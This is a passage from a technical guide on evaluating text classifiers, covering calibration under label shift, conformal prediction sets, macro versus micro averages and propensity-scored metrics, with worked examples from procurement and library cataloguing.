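| SAFETY GLOVES | Protective gloves | Protective gloves | Yes |

No text-only classifier can get more than four of the five right, so the ceiling is 80%. In general, if n(t, c) is the number of lines with text t and code c, and N is the number of all lines, then

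ceiling = (1/N) · Σ max n(t, c)

where the maximum is over the codes c and the sum is over the different texts t. The calculation needs no model, only a count.

For the most detailed codes, Gupta finds a ceiling of 79.4% in California and 98.4% in Washington, where the long product titles nearly always determine the code. In California, only 9.8% of distinct texts have conflicting codes, but they include popular items and make up 47.6% of all lines. The ceiling is higher for coarser codes, reaching 89.2% at California's top level, because some conflicts are between codes in the same broad category.

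Accuracies from two collections are therefore hard to compare. On the random splits, naive Bayes scores 33 points lower in California than in Washington, while the ceilings differ by 19 points. Conflicting codes probably explain much, but not all, of the difference.

The real limit may be lower than the ceiling. A text that occurs only once has no duplicate with a conflicting label, so the formula counts it as fully predictable, even if two buyers would have coded it differently. In the example, the formula counts the toner and the gloves this way.

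A low ceiling can also have causes other than careless buyers. When a California purchase order carried several codes, the state published only the first, so some of the conflicts in Gupta's data are between codes that were both valid. Others could come from a change in coding practice over the three years. A classifier that also receives the date, the supplier or the buying department could resolve some of these conflicts and exceed the ceiling. If an office's purchase lines have a low ceiling, adding such fields is likely to help more than a better text model.

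## Whether confidence scores and thresholds still hold after a shift

A classifier can be useful even for texts that don't determine their label, provided it gives them low confidence. Two of the three invented lines that read "FILTER" carry the code for vehicle filters, so the ideal classifier would predict "vehicle filters" with 67% confidence. An office can then send such lines to a person, as long as the scores are calibrated, but a classifier that was well calibrated last year may not be this year.

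### Measuring calibration

Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so developers sort them into groups with similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Take 1,000 invented predictions:

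| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 200 | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 60% to 80% | 300 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Above 80% | 500 | 94% | 86% | 8 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 points. This classifier is overconfident throughout, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* points out that a program is perfectly calibrated if it ignores the text and gives every entry the same probabilities, equal to the label proportions.

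Small samples also raise ECE, because it averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 25 predictions with 80% confidence, the share it gets right will typically differ from 80% by about six points. ECE will therefore tend to be higher when calculated from one month's entries than from a whole year's, even if nothing has changed.

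### How a low ECE can hide rare labels

The ECE above is a top-label ECE, since it uses only the label that the classifier ranks first. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions of weakness type, each with 90% confidence. It predicts cross-site scripting 950 times and is right 874 times (92%). It predicts a race condition the other 50 times and is right 26 times (52%). Overall, 900 of the 1,000 predictions are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Yet an analyst who trusts the race-condition labels because they have 90% confidence will be wrong almost half the time.

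Per-label calibration treats each label separately. Among entries to which the classifier assigns the label "race condition" with a probability of 0.3, about 30% should be race conditions, whether or not that was the most probable label. Developers can calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) for each label and average the results.

A label's expected calibration error (ECE) can still mislead when the label is rare. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 entries rightly get a probability near zero for some label. The other 100 get 0.90, but only 50 of them carry the label. The predicted probability for those 100 is 40 points too high, but they are 1% of the entries, so the label's ECE is only 0.4 points.

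Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, propose grouping the entries that receive the label separately from those that don't, and counting every group equally. With one group of each kind, the example gives (0 + 40)/2 = 20 points, a much better warning. They also show that sorting entries into groups of equal size makes rare labels look the best calibrated, because nearly every group then contains only entries that plainly lack the label. Groups of equal width can hold very few predictions. On RCV1, a collection of news articles with 103 topics, 73% of the non-empty groups held ten predictions or fewer, compared with 22% under the new method.

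They then used their measure to compare ways of training BERT on RCV1. The last three columns give the average calibration error, in percentage points, for labels in three frequency bands.

| Training method | Macro-F1 | 1,000 or more training examples | 100 to 999 | Fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.8 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Extra copies of entries with rare labels | 68.7 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
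| Extra weight on positive examples, scaled by label frequency | 67.2 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Adding extra copies of rare-label examples improved macro-F1 but made the scores for rare labels less reliable, and giving those examples extra weight made the scores much less reliable. This is probably because both methods make rare labels look more common in training than they are, which in effect creates another label shift. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right with high confidence, improved both classification and calibration. The test set contains an average of about 1,600 examples per rare label, so these figures are more reliable than most catalogues could provide.

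### Temperature scaling and bias correction

Developers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the classifier. The bias-corrected temperature scaling that Alexandari and colleagues recommend turns a network's raw scores z into the probabilities

p(y) = exp(z_y/T + b_y) / Σ exp(z_k/T + b_k)

where the sum is over all labels k, T is the temperature and b_y is the constant for label y. Plain temperature scaling leaves out the constants. Developers choose T and the constants to make the reference labels of a validation set as probable as possible. Suppose the raw scores for three labels are 2, 1 and 0:

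| | Label A | Label B | Label C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| With T = 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| With T = 2 and b = 0.7 for label B | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The temperature makes the classifier less confident without changing which label ranks first, but the per-label constants can change the ranking, so developers should check accuracy again after fitting them. The constant for a label with only three validation examples will be very unreliable.

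### What a new label mix does to a threshold

Calibration holds only for a particular label mix. If two labels used to be equally common and one now makes up 80% of entries, the odds correction raises a score of 0.50 for that label to 0.80, so a score that was right under the old mix is now 0.30 too low.

A fixed threshold has the same problem. Suppose the office that buys stationery, software and consulting accepts predictions with at least 90% confidence. The table shows what happens to 100 purchases of each kind.

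| | Accepted | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stationery | 90 | 1 |
| Software | 70 | 5 |
| Consulting | 40 | 10 |

Under label shift these numbers stay the same, but the office's totals don't. The mix moves from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 30% and 30%:

| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to people | 19% | 31% |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Undetected errors per 10,000 purchases | 270 | 490 |

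Staff have more to check, and more errors still get past them. The office could lower the threshold to restore the old workload or raise it to restore the old error rate, but it can't do both without a better classifier.

The workload is also an unreliable sign of rising errors. The office can see at once how many purchases it sends to people, but not how many accepted predictions are wrong. If a kind of purchase that the classifier often gets wrong became more common, and the classifier accepted 81% of those purchases, the same as its average, the workload would stay at 19% while errors rose.

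### Five text collections under simulated shift

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measures these effects on five public collections. It focuses on typed decision models, which take a text and a list of possible labels and return a probability for each label, without training on the user's own entries. The best known is Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. The paper compares Jev with two open models of the same type, ordinary language models, and two trained classifiers, including a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large.

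They simulated label shift as follows:

1. Draw a new label mix at random, centred on the mix in the training set.
2. Draw test entries with replacement until their labels match the new mix.
3. Score every model on this new sample, using its saved probabilities.
4. Compare the ECE with that of another resampled test set whose mix has not changed.

The comparison in step 4 matters because resampling alone raised ECE by up to 1.4 points. The main tests, which were fixed in advance, used 50 new mixes with moderate shift. The table gives the results in percentage points. A positive figure in the fifth column means shift raised ECE more for Jev than for DeBERTa.

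| Collection | Labels | Jev's ECE, no shift | DeBERTa's ECE, no shift | Extra rise for Jev under shift | Change in Jev's ECE after EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 9.5 | 11.1 | 1.7 | −2.7 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 27.9 | 14.1 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
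| Types of question | 6 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |

In the last two columns, only the 1.7, −2.7 and −1.8 are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Even the 1.7 is doubtful, because it depends on which 50 mixes Iqbal and colleagues drew. When they averaged over 2,000 mixes, the extra rise was 0.4 points on financial news and no more than one point on any collection. They conclude that Jev isn't clearly more fragile than a trained classifier.

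Shift also had little effect, on average, on how well the thresholds worked. Each model's threshold was set to accept 80% of a labelled development set. On financial news, 20.5% of Jev's accepted predictions were wrong before the shift and 20.9% after it. DeBERTa's error rate at its own threshold was 7.9% before the shift, so the choice of model mattered far more than the shift.

But the average is small partly because of the design. The share of accepted entries is a weighted average over the labels, and the simulated mixes average out to the training mix, so the share accepted should also average out to roughly its old value. Much the same applies to errors. Some individual shifts sharply raised the error rate among accepted predictions, by up to 22 points for Jev on hate speech and up to 35 points for one ordinary language model on financial news. A catalogue goes through one shift at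 a time, so the spread of these results matters more to its owner than their mean.

### How much the corrections helped

The last column of the table shows Jev's gain from the EM algorithm, which estimates the new label mix from unlabelled entries and corrects the scores to match. EM also needs the old mix, which Jev lacks because it wasn't trained on these collections, so Iqbal and colleagues used the average of its predicted probabilities on the development set. Alexandari and colleagues likewise advise taking the old mix from average scores rather than label counts. When Iqbal and colleagues started EM from the true label shares instead, Jev's ECE on shifted financial news rose to 17.2 points, compared with 10.7 points with no correction.

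EM helped where Jev was badly calibrated to begin with. The improvement held on five other sets of 50 mixes, but it was small compared with what labelled data achieved. On hate speech, EM alone reduced Jev's average ECE under shift from 27.1 points to 25.4, while bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM reduced it to 7.1.

The labelled data came from the development set, which had the old mix. Most of the gain therefore came from repairing faults that Jev had before any shift, and an office with an old validation set could make the same repairs without labelling anything new. The constants seem to matter, because in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and collection, shift raised ECE more with temperature scaling alone than with no correction.

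These results are a best case for EM because the simulation changes only the label mix. On the two collections of requests, each model also chose from only 18 to 22 labels, and the right one was always among them. Iqbal and colleagues measured only top-label ECE, so their results don't show whether the corrected scores are reliable for rare labels.

### When fresh data make calibration worse

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* tests recalibration on real changes over time, though its models predict clicks on online advertisements rather than classify text. The data are 40 million advertisement views from ten days in October 2014. For logistic regression, ECE was 38% to 45% lower on a random split than on the nearest later day, depending on the training run. For two neural networks, the difference varied too much between runs to support any conclusion. Calibration did not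 get steadily worse with time. After one cut-off date, the average ECE of logistic regression on the next four days was 0.91, 1.16, 0.82 and 0.57 points.

The study then recalibrated the models for each test day, using labelled data from the six hours before the test period. This made ECE worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, again depending on the run, probably because those hours differed from the day that followed. Too little data is an unlikely cause, since each six-hour sample contained at least 620,000 views. In the worst case, logistic regression predicted too few clicks on one evening and too many on the next day. The correction learned from the evening raised the next day's predictions further, and ECE rose from 0.54 to 1.12 points.

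For test days with a full day of data, recalibration with six hours of data did harm in 13 to 17 of 36 cases. That fell to 3 to 5 cases with twelve hours, but rose to 9 to 11 with 24 hours. The reason for this rise remained unclear in the study. A sample of about 5% of the views, spread over the same twelve hours, worked nearly as well as all of them.

Recalibrating on too short a period is an easy mistake to make with a catalogue too, although hours of advertising don't translate directly into months of purchasing. An office that recalibrates on the last week of its financial year may fit its scores to a rush of unusual purchases. It would be safer to spread the same number of labelled entries over several months, and to choose the number of months by rolling evaluation on past data.

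### Prediction sets and their coverage

Instead of one label and a confidence score, a classifier can return a set of labels that probably includes the right one. A librarian could then choose from three subject categories instead of thirty. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing these sets so that they contain the right label for at least, say, 90% of entries. This share is called coverage. For a single-label task, the simplest version works like this:

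1. Set aside some labelled entries for calibration, say 99.
2. Give each of them a misfit score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the reference label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new entry, include every label whose misfit score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, this means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

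If the new entry is exchangeable with the 99, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. The classifier's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, although poor probabilities lead to larger sets.

Label shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the sets cover 95% of stationery purchases, 85% of software and 65% of consulting. Under the old mix, average coverage is

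0.7 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% + 0.1 × 65% = 90%

Under the new mix it is 83%, even though coverage for each label is the same as before.

Podkopaev and Ramdas offer two solutions in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, one of which is to weight each calibration entry by p_new(y)/p_old(y) before picking the threshold. This restores the guarantee exactly if the office knows the ratios, but only approximately if it estimates them from unlabelled entries.

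The other solution is to set a separate threshold for each label, using only the calibration entries with that label. Each label then has its own 90% guarantee, so a change in the mix can't bring average coverage below 90%, and nobody has to estimate the mix. However, a label needs at least 9 calibration entries for a 90% guarantee and 19 for a 95% guarantee. With fewer, that label must be included in every set to keep the guarantee.

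### Prediction sets with a long tail

Rare labels make the choice between average and per-label coverage difficult. In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) tested prediction sets for both kinds of coverage on photographs of 330 plant species. The most common species had about 100 times as many photographs as the rarest. Standard sets reached their target of 90% average coverage, but their coverage was 66% when averaged over species with the 33 rarest given ten times the weight of the others.

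Separate thresholds solved that problem but made the sets so large that they were nearly useless. The sets averaged 58 species for a 90% guarantee and 263 for a 95% guarantee. On a second collection, with 857 kinds of plants and animals, the sets for a 95% guarantee averaged 827 kinds.

Macro-coverage, the plain average of the labels' coverages, is a compromise. Ding introduced it earlier with other colleagues, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to guarantee it. Their method uses one threshold for all labels and gives every label equal weight in choosing it. With scores that also account for how common each species is, sets with guaranteed 95% macro-coverage on the 330 species contained an average of only 4.4 species. Under pure label shift, macro-coverage stays the same for the same reason that average recall does. Some rare labels may still have very low coverage, because macro-coverage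 is an average.

Two papers address rare labels more directly. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) aims to narrow the difference in coverage between common and rare labels, but it guarantees only average coverage. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) looks for thresholds for labels with no calibration entries, and reports failures on long-tailed data.

Combining prediction sets with abstention can also lower coverage among the sets an office uses. Suppose 1,000 sets have 90% coverage, so 100 of them miss the right label. If 400 of the sets contain every label, the office will send those entries to a person. A set with every label can't miss, so all 100 misses are among the 600 sets the office uses, and coverage there is 83%. An office that acts only on small sets should therefore measure coverage on those sets alone, or use a method that controls the error rate among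 them, such as the one in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026).

### Unlabelled correction or a new labelled sample

Correcting the scores from unlabelled entries takes little effort, and an office can do it every week. If only the label mix has changed, this correction can be enough to keep both confidence scores and prediction sets valid.

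If the texts or the labelling rules may have changed too, unlabelled entries can't show whether confidence scores and thresholds still hold, however many there are. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this for per-label thresholds in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. Two different shifts can produce the same texts with different labels. For example, messages about a shop's new app might be complaints after one shift and questions after the other. A method that has to be reliable after either shift must include both labels in its prediction sets, so the sets are larger than necessary in at least one case.

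Experiments by Han and colleagues on images and recorded movements show that old thresholds can fail badly for one label while average coverage stays high. With a single threshold set on clip art of 65 kinds of object, prediction sets for photographs had an average coverage of 98.1%, but coverage for one kind was 19.2%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind, also on clip art, raised the lowest coverage to 86.4%. However, when they moved an action-recognition system to a different collection of recordings, separate thresholds left average coverage at 49% and coverage for the worst label near zero. They could not have predicted from the old data alone which of these results to expect.

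Labelling recent examples settles whether scores and thresholds still hold after a shift, but it can be expensive. For 60 categories, the method needs at least 74 recent examples of each before it can set a useful 90% threshold for all of them with 95% confidence. The same formula also requires 74 examples for each of the 56 top-level purchase codes, or 4,144 in total, which a large office could label. California's 13,399 detailed codes would need 126 examples each, or about 1.7 million in total, which is roughly five times the number of purchase lines in the state's data. A random sample would have to be even larger, because most of its examples would belong to common codes.

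Checking the overall error rate takes far fewer labels. If the office in the earlier example labels 400 randomly chosen accepted purchases and 7.1% of the predictions are wrong, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is small enough to distinguish 7.1% from the old 3.3%. The sample must come from the accepted purchases. Staff already label the purchases that the classifier sends them, but those labels don't measure errors among its confident predictions.

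For most catalogues, it makes sense to start with the data the office already has. The office can fit the temperature and the constants on its old validation set and estimate the new mix of labels from unlabelled entries. It can then label a few hundred accepted entries spread over recent months. If the error rate in that sample is acceptable, the office can keep the threshold. If not, it should raise the threshold and check it on a second sample, because a threshold chosen on one sample will look slightly better on that sample than on new entries.

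## How much rare labels should count

A sample of 400 entries is large enough to check an overall error rate, but most labels in a long list will not appear in it. Developers have to decide how much rare labels should count in a score. Besides the micro average, they can use the macro average, which counts every label equally, or propensity-scored metrics, which give rare labels extra weight because annotators may have left them out more often.

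### The case for counting every entry equally

A procurement office that corrects miscoded purchases by hand spends about as long on a common code as on a rare one. The total time it spends on corrections therefore depends on the number of errors, which accuracy and the micro average measure.

Scores that count every entry equally are also more precise. For the severity levels predicted by the fine-tuned model of Dixit and colleagues, the 95% interval is ±0.5 points for accuracy and ±0.9 for macro-F1. On a random sample of 2,000 entries, the intervals widen to ±2.0 and ±3.3. Only 1.9% of the test entries have Low severity, but that level's F1 counts for a quarter of macro-F1.

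This imprecision can affect which model developers choose. Dixit and colleagues compared five saved versions of a model on 1,000 validation entries. From the fourth version to the fifth, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.3%, while macro-F1 fell from 62.1% to 58.6%. They suggest that someone who cares more about the rarer severity levels might prefer the fourth version. But only about 17 of the entries have Low severity, so two or three predictions could account for the whole drop in macro-F1.

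In a multi-label catalogue, the micro average gives more weight to books with many subject terms. Kähler and colleagues instead calculate precision and recall for each book and average the results, so every book counts equally. Common terms still dominate this average because they appear on many books.

### The case for counting every label equally

If common labels dominate the score, a classifier can ignore most labels and still score well. Schultheis, Kotłowski and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Generalized test utilities for long-tail performance in extreme multi-label classification*, using a collection of Amazon products with about 13,000 labels. They trained one classifier on all the labels and another on only the 1,000 most common, then tested both against the full set. The table gives the results when each classifier had to suggest one or five labels per product.

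| | One suggestion: all labels | One suggestion: 1,000 labels | Five suggestions: all labels | Five suggestions: 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 93.0% | 93.1% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 32.8% | 3.8% |
| Coverage | 15.2% | 5.1% | 60.9% | 7.5% |

Coverage is the share of labels that the classifier assigns correctly at least once. With one suggestion per product, leaving out more than 90% of the labels did not lower precision, presumably because most products have some common label that is easy to get right. But macro-F1 and coverage fell by about two thirds, and with five suggestions they fell by almost 90%.

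Missing a rare label can matter a great deal to the people who use a catalogue. A search for "economics" returns thousands of books even if the classifier misses a few, but a search for an obscure term may return nothing if the classifier never assigns it. Kähler and colleagues make this argument for library subject terms.

Micro and macro averages can also move in different directions. Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *AutoTail-BSFGM*, changed how they trained a language model to improve its performance on small categories of Chinese research papers. On held-out titles, the average recall over 13 categories rose by 1.22 points, while accuracy was flat or slightly lower. They report both figures, and readers need both to see that the small categories gained while the large ones lost little.

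A macro average also depends on which labels it includes. The German National Library has 204,056 subject terms in its list, and its test set contains 8,978 of them. If a classifier had an average F1 of 0.30 on those 8,978 terms, and the scoring program counted every other term as zero, macro-F1 would be 0.013. Developers who publish a macro average should say how many labels it covers and how they treated labels without test examples.

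### Two formulas called macro-F1

Some researchers use the name macro-F1 not for the plain mean of the labels' F1 scores but for a different calculation, in which they average precision and recall over the labels first and then take the harmonic mean:

macro-F1′ = 2 · macro-precision · macro-recall / (macro-precision + macro-recall)

The two often agree closely. In the earlier example of cross-site scripting, SQL injection and race conditions, both come to 0.64 if the undefined precision counts as zero. But they can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a library has two subject terms, beekeeping and falconry, and each applies to 100 books:

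| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping: precision / recall | 1.00 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Falconry: precision / recall | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Mean of the F1 scores | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| F1 of the mean precision and recall | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Classifier A finds only ten of the beekeeping books and assigns falconry to 900 books that are not about it. It does poorly on both terms, so the mean of its F1 scores is low. But it ranks first under the second formula, because its high precision on beekeeping makes up for its low precision on falconry.

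Macro-F1 can mean either the mean of the labels' F1 scores or the F1 score calculated from their mean precision and mean recall. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), Opitz and Burst proved in 2019 that the two formulas can differ by up to 0.5. The second can't be broken down into a contribution from each label, so nobody can trace a change in it to particular labels. The mean of the F1 scores is the better choice for a catalogue, and a published macro-F1 should come with its formula.

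### The case for propensity scores

Both averages treat the reference labels as complete, which they can't be when the label list is very long. *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions* (Jain, Prabhu and Varma, 2016) illustrates this with the Wikipedia article on the *Divine Comedy*. Editors had given it 15 labels, including "Epic poems in Italian", but had left out "Dante Alighieri" and "Allegory", so a classifier that suggested either would be marked wrong.

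Rare labels probably go missing more often than common ones. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification With Missing Labels* (2020) illustrates this with films. Many people who would like an independent film have never seen it, while few potential fans of a blockbuster have missed it. Similarly, an indexer may not think of a subject term that colleagues have used only twice.

If we know a label's propensity, we can correct for the missing records. Suppose 100 books are about beekeeping and librarians recorded the term for 50 of them, so its propensity is 0.5. A classifier suggests the term for 80 of the 100 books, and about 40 of those have it on record. Counting each recorded match as 1/0.5 = 2 gives about 80, the number of correct suggestions.

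Jain and colleagues apply this to precision at k, the share of a classifier's top k suggestions that are right:

propensity-scored precision = (1/k) · Σ y_l / p_l

The sum is over the k suggested labels. Here y_l is 1 if the record contains label l and 0 if it doesn't, and p_l is the label's propensity. On average, the result equals the precision the classifier would have on complete records, as long as the propensities are right and annotators never record a label that doesn't apply.

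True propensities are rarely available, so Jain and colleagues estimate them from how often each label occurs:

p_l = 1 / (1 + C · (N_l + B)^(−A)), where C = (ln N − 1) · (B + 1)^A

- **N_l** is the number of training entries with label l. The more there are, the closer the propensity is to 1.
- **N** is the number of all training entries.
- **A** controls how quickly the propensity rises as a label becomes more common.
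- **B** is a constant added to every count. It reduces the differences between the rarest labels and allows the formula to handle a label with no training entries.
- **C** sets the starting point. For a label with a single training entry, the terms with A and B cancel out and the propensity is 1/ln N.

They chose A and B using two collections in which they could identify some of the missing labels. On Wikipedia, they assumed that an article in a narrow category also belongs in every broader category that contains it, and counted those that editors had left out. This gave A = 0.5 and B = 0.4. On Amazon, where the labels are related products, they used records of what customers had viewed and bought together, which gave A = 0.6 and B = 2.6. For other collections, they suggest the averages, 0.55 and 1.5.

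With those averages and the 167,281 full texts in the German National Library's training set, the formula gives:

| Training books with the term | Propensity | Weight of a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12.0 |
| 10 | 17% | 5.8 |
| 100 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 |

Jain and colleagues argue that one formula can both correct for missing labels and reward rare ones, which are often more informative. They report that their method increased the click-through rate of search advertisements in Bing. That is good evidence that the method was useful for advertising, but it doesn't show that the estimated propensities were right.

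### Problems with the propensity formula

Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*. They call missing labels and rare labels "rather orthogonal problems" that need different tools. A label can be rare because it seldom applies, even if annotators record it whenever it does.

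The formula gives implausible results. Precision can't exceed 100%, but Schultheis and colleagues calculated a propensity-scored precision of 197% for one classifier's top suggestions on a Wikipedia collection and 326% on an Amazon one. Chance could explain a figure above 100% for a few entries but hardly for a whole test set, so the propensities must be far too low. Researchers usually divide the score by the highest value any classifier could have reached, which lowers these figures to 31% and 30%. The scores then look normal, but they no longer estimate precision on complete records.

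The propensities also change when a collection merely grows. In the library example, a term with 10 training books has a propensity of 17%. If the library copied its whole training set ten times, the term would have 100 training books out of 1.67 million and a propensity of 37%, even though librarians had recorded nothing new. With enough copies, the propensity would approach 100%, implying that almost no labels were missing. A classifier's score on a growing catalogue could therefore change from one year to the next just because the catalogue had grown.

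There is also little evidence for the standard values of A and B. When Schultheis and colleagues tried to repeat the estimate on Wikipedia, only about 40,000 of 500,000 labels had enough narrower categories below them to be used. About 300,000 had none, so the procedure could never count them as missing. Labels of similar frequency had widely different propensities. A label's propensity can also depend on the text, since editors are unlikely to forget the label "Italy" for an article with "Italy" in its title.

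Propensity scores work when the propensities are right. Schultheis and colleagues deleted labels with known probabilities from a collection of Amazon products. Using those probabilities, they estimated one classifier's precision at 86.6%, very close to the true 86.3%. Using a different propensity formula, they got 183% for that classifier and 389% for another whose true precision was only 78.9%, so the formula ranked the worse classifier higher.

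They recommend checking classifiers on test data with controlled missing labels, even if the set is small. A librarian could judge the classifier's suggestions for a few hundred random books from the library without seeing the old records. If 150 of the suggested rare terms apply and the old records contain 90 of them, the propensity of those terms is about 0.6. The estimate leaves out terms the classifier didn't suggest, but it is at least based on the library's own books.

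Propensity-scored precision is also surprisingly insensitive to performance on rare labels. In the 2023 experiment by Schultheis and colleagues, ignoring over 90% of the labels lowered it by only 1% to 20%, compared with 60% to 90% for the macro measures and coverage. The drop is small because propensity-scored precision gives rare labels only moderately more weight than common ones. In the library example, a term with one training book counts about 8.5 times as much as a term with 1,000, whereas macro-recall would give each of the rare term's books 1,000 times as much weight as each of the common term's.

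Coverage had to fall sharply, since a classifier with 1,000 labels can cover at most about 8% of a list of 13,000, so this result doesn't prove that the macro measures are right and propensity scores wrong. How far a score should fall when a classifier ignores rare labels depends on how much those labels matter to the catalogue's users.

### Choosing weights without claiming that labels are missing

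Developers who want something between micro and macro can choose the weights directly. One option that Schultheis and colleagues discuss is to weight each label by a power of its frequency. Applied to recall, this gives

weighted recall = Σ n_l^(1−β) · recall_l / Σ n_l^(1−β)

where n_l is the number of test entries with label l. With β = 0 this is micro-recall, and with β = 1 it is macro-recall. Suppose three labels have 1,000, 100 and 10 test entries, and the classifier's recall for them is 90%, 60% and 20%:

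| β | Weighted recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 57% |

The value of β is a judgement about how much rare labels matter, and readers can openly disagree with it. A propensity formula contains the same kind of judgement, but there it looks like an estimate of missing records.

Rare labels aren't always the important ones. Dixit and colleagues trained a second version of their logistic regression that gives more weight to rare values. When they calculated severity from the predicted CVSS components, recall rose from 6.2% to 19.2% for Low severity but fell from 73.3% to 57.1% for Critical. The test set had 4,800 Critical entries and about 690 Low ones, so the second version missed roughly 780 more Critical vulnerabilities and found 90 more Low ones. Accuracy stayed at 67.1% because it also got more Medium entries right, and macro-F1 rose from 51.6% to 53.9%. A security team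 would probably prefer the first version, even though the second has the same accuracy and a higher macro-F1.

When some labels matter more than others, weighting them by how serious an error would be is better than weighting them by frequency. Otherwise, a procurement office that wants totals can rely mainly on the micro average, while a library that wants every term findable should give more weight to the macro average. Propensity scores are worth using if someone has measured the propensities.

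### Frequency bands

Developers can see where a classifier fails by grouping labels into frequency bands and scoring each band separately. A single average can't show this, however it is weighted. *Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification on EU Legislation* divides its 4,271 EuroVoc concepts into three bands by how many training laws carry them. The 746 frequent concepts appear in more than 50 training laws, the 3,362 few-shot concepts in between one and about 50, and the 163 zero-shot concepts in none.

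The scores below are the share of the top five suggested labels that were correct. For laws with fewer than five labels, only that many suggestions were counted.

| Method | All | Frequent | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.796 | 0.835 | 0.686 | 0.028 |
| Network that uses the words in label names | 0.718 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.438 |
| Logistic regression | 0.710 | 0.767 | 0.508 | 0.011 |
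| Exact match with the label name | 0.097 | 0.219 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

BERT has the best overall score but almost never finds concepts that were absent from its training data. The simplest method, which looks for the concept's name in the text, is seven times as good at finding them. The first column does not show this difference, which matters to an office that expects many new labels.

However, the zero-shot scores may be too high. Exact matching scores lower on all concepts together than in any single band, which would be impossible if the overall score were an average of the band scores. Each band's score probably comes from ranking only the concepts in that band. Picking the right concept from 163 is much easier than from 4,271, so the 0.438 probably overstates how often the network would suggest the right new concept in practice.

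### Where to put the boundaries

Label frequencies usually range from one to many thousands, so boundaries at powers of ten work well. The ZBW, a German economics library, uses them for the system that indexes its English publications. In a presentation, Rajendram Bashyam and Kasprzik (2026), in *Automation of content indexing with machine learning methods and Annif*, give the share of correct subject terms that the system missed:

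| Training examples | Terms missed |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 84% |
| 11–100 | 63% |
| 101–1,000 | 52% |
| More than 1,000 | 40% |

Rarity is clearly part of the problem but not all of it. The system missed the term "United States" most often, 2,629 times, followed by "Theory" and "World". It reads only titles and authors' keywords, which may well leave out the country a paper is about.

Labels without training examples need their own band. A boundary is also useful wherever the method changes, for example at the minimum number of examples a label needs to be included in training. Each band should contain enough test examples for a usable score. About 400 are enough for a 95% interval of ±5 points, and neighbouring bands with fewer can be merged. Developers should set the bands before they see the scores, because a different boundary can change the result.

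The cutoff for counting a label as rare can change which system scores higher, as it did in the ZBW's comparison of its own system with a large language model. The language model had the higher macro-F1 (0.172 against 0.164) on the 1,650 terms that occurred at most twice in the test set, but the ZBW's system had the higher macro-F1 (0.211 against 0.188) on the 2,475 terms that occurred at most five times.

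That comparison groups terms by how often they occur in the test set, which is less reliable than grouping them by how often they occur in the training set. Suppose a term has 60 training examples and the test set is one thirtieth the size of the training set. The term should occur in the test set about twice, but by chance it will be absent from 14% of such test sets and occur five or more times in 5% of them. A new test set would therefore move many terms to other groups, even though the classifier hadn't changed. Training counts would stay the same, and they measure how many examples the classifier had to learn from.

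### When a label moves to another band

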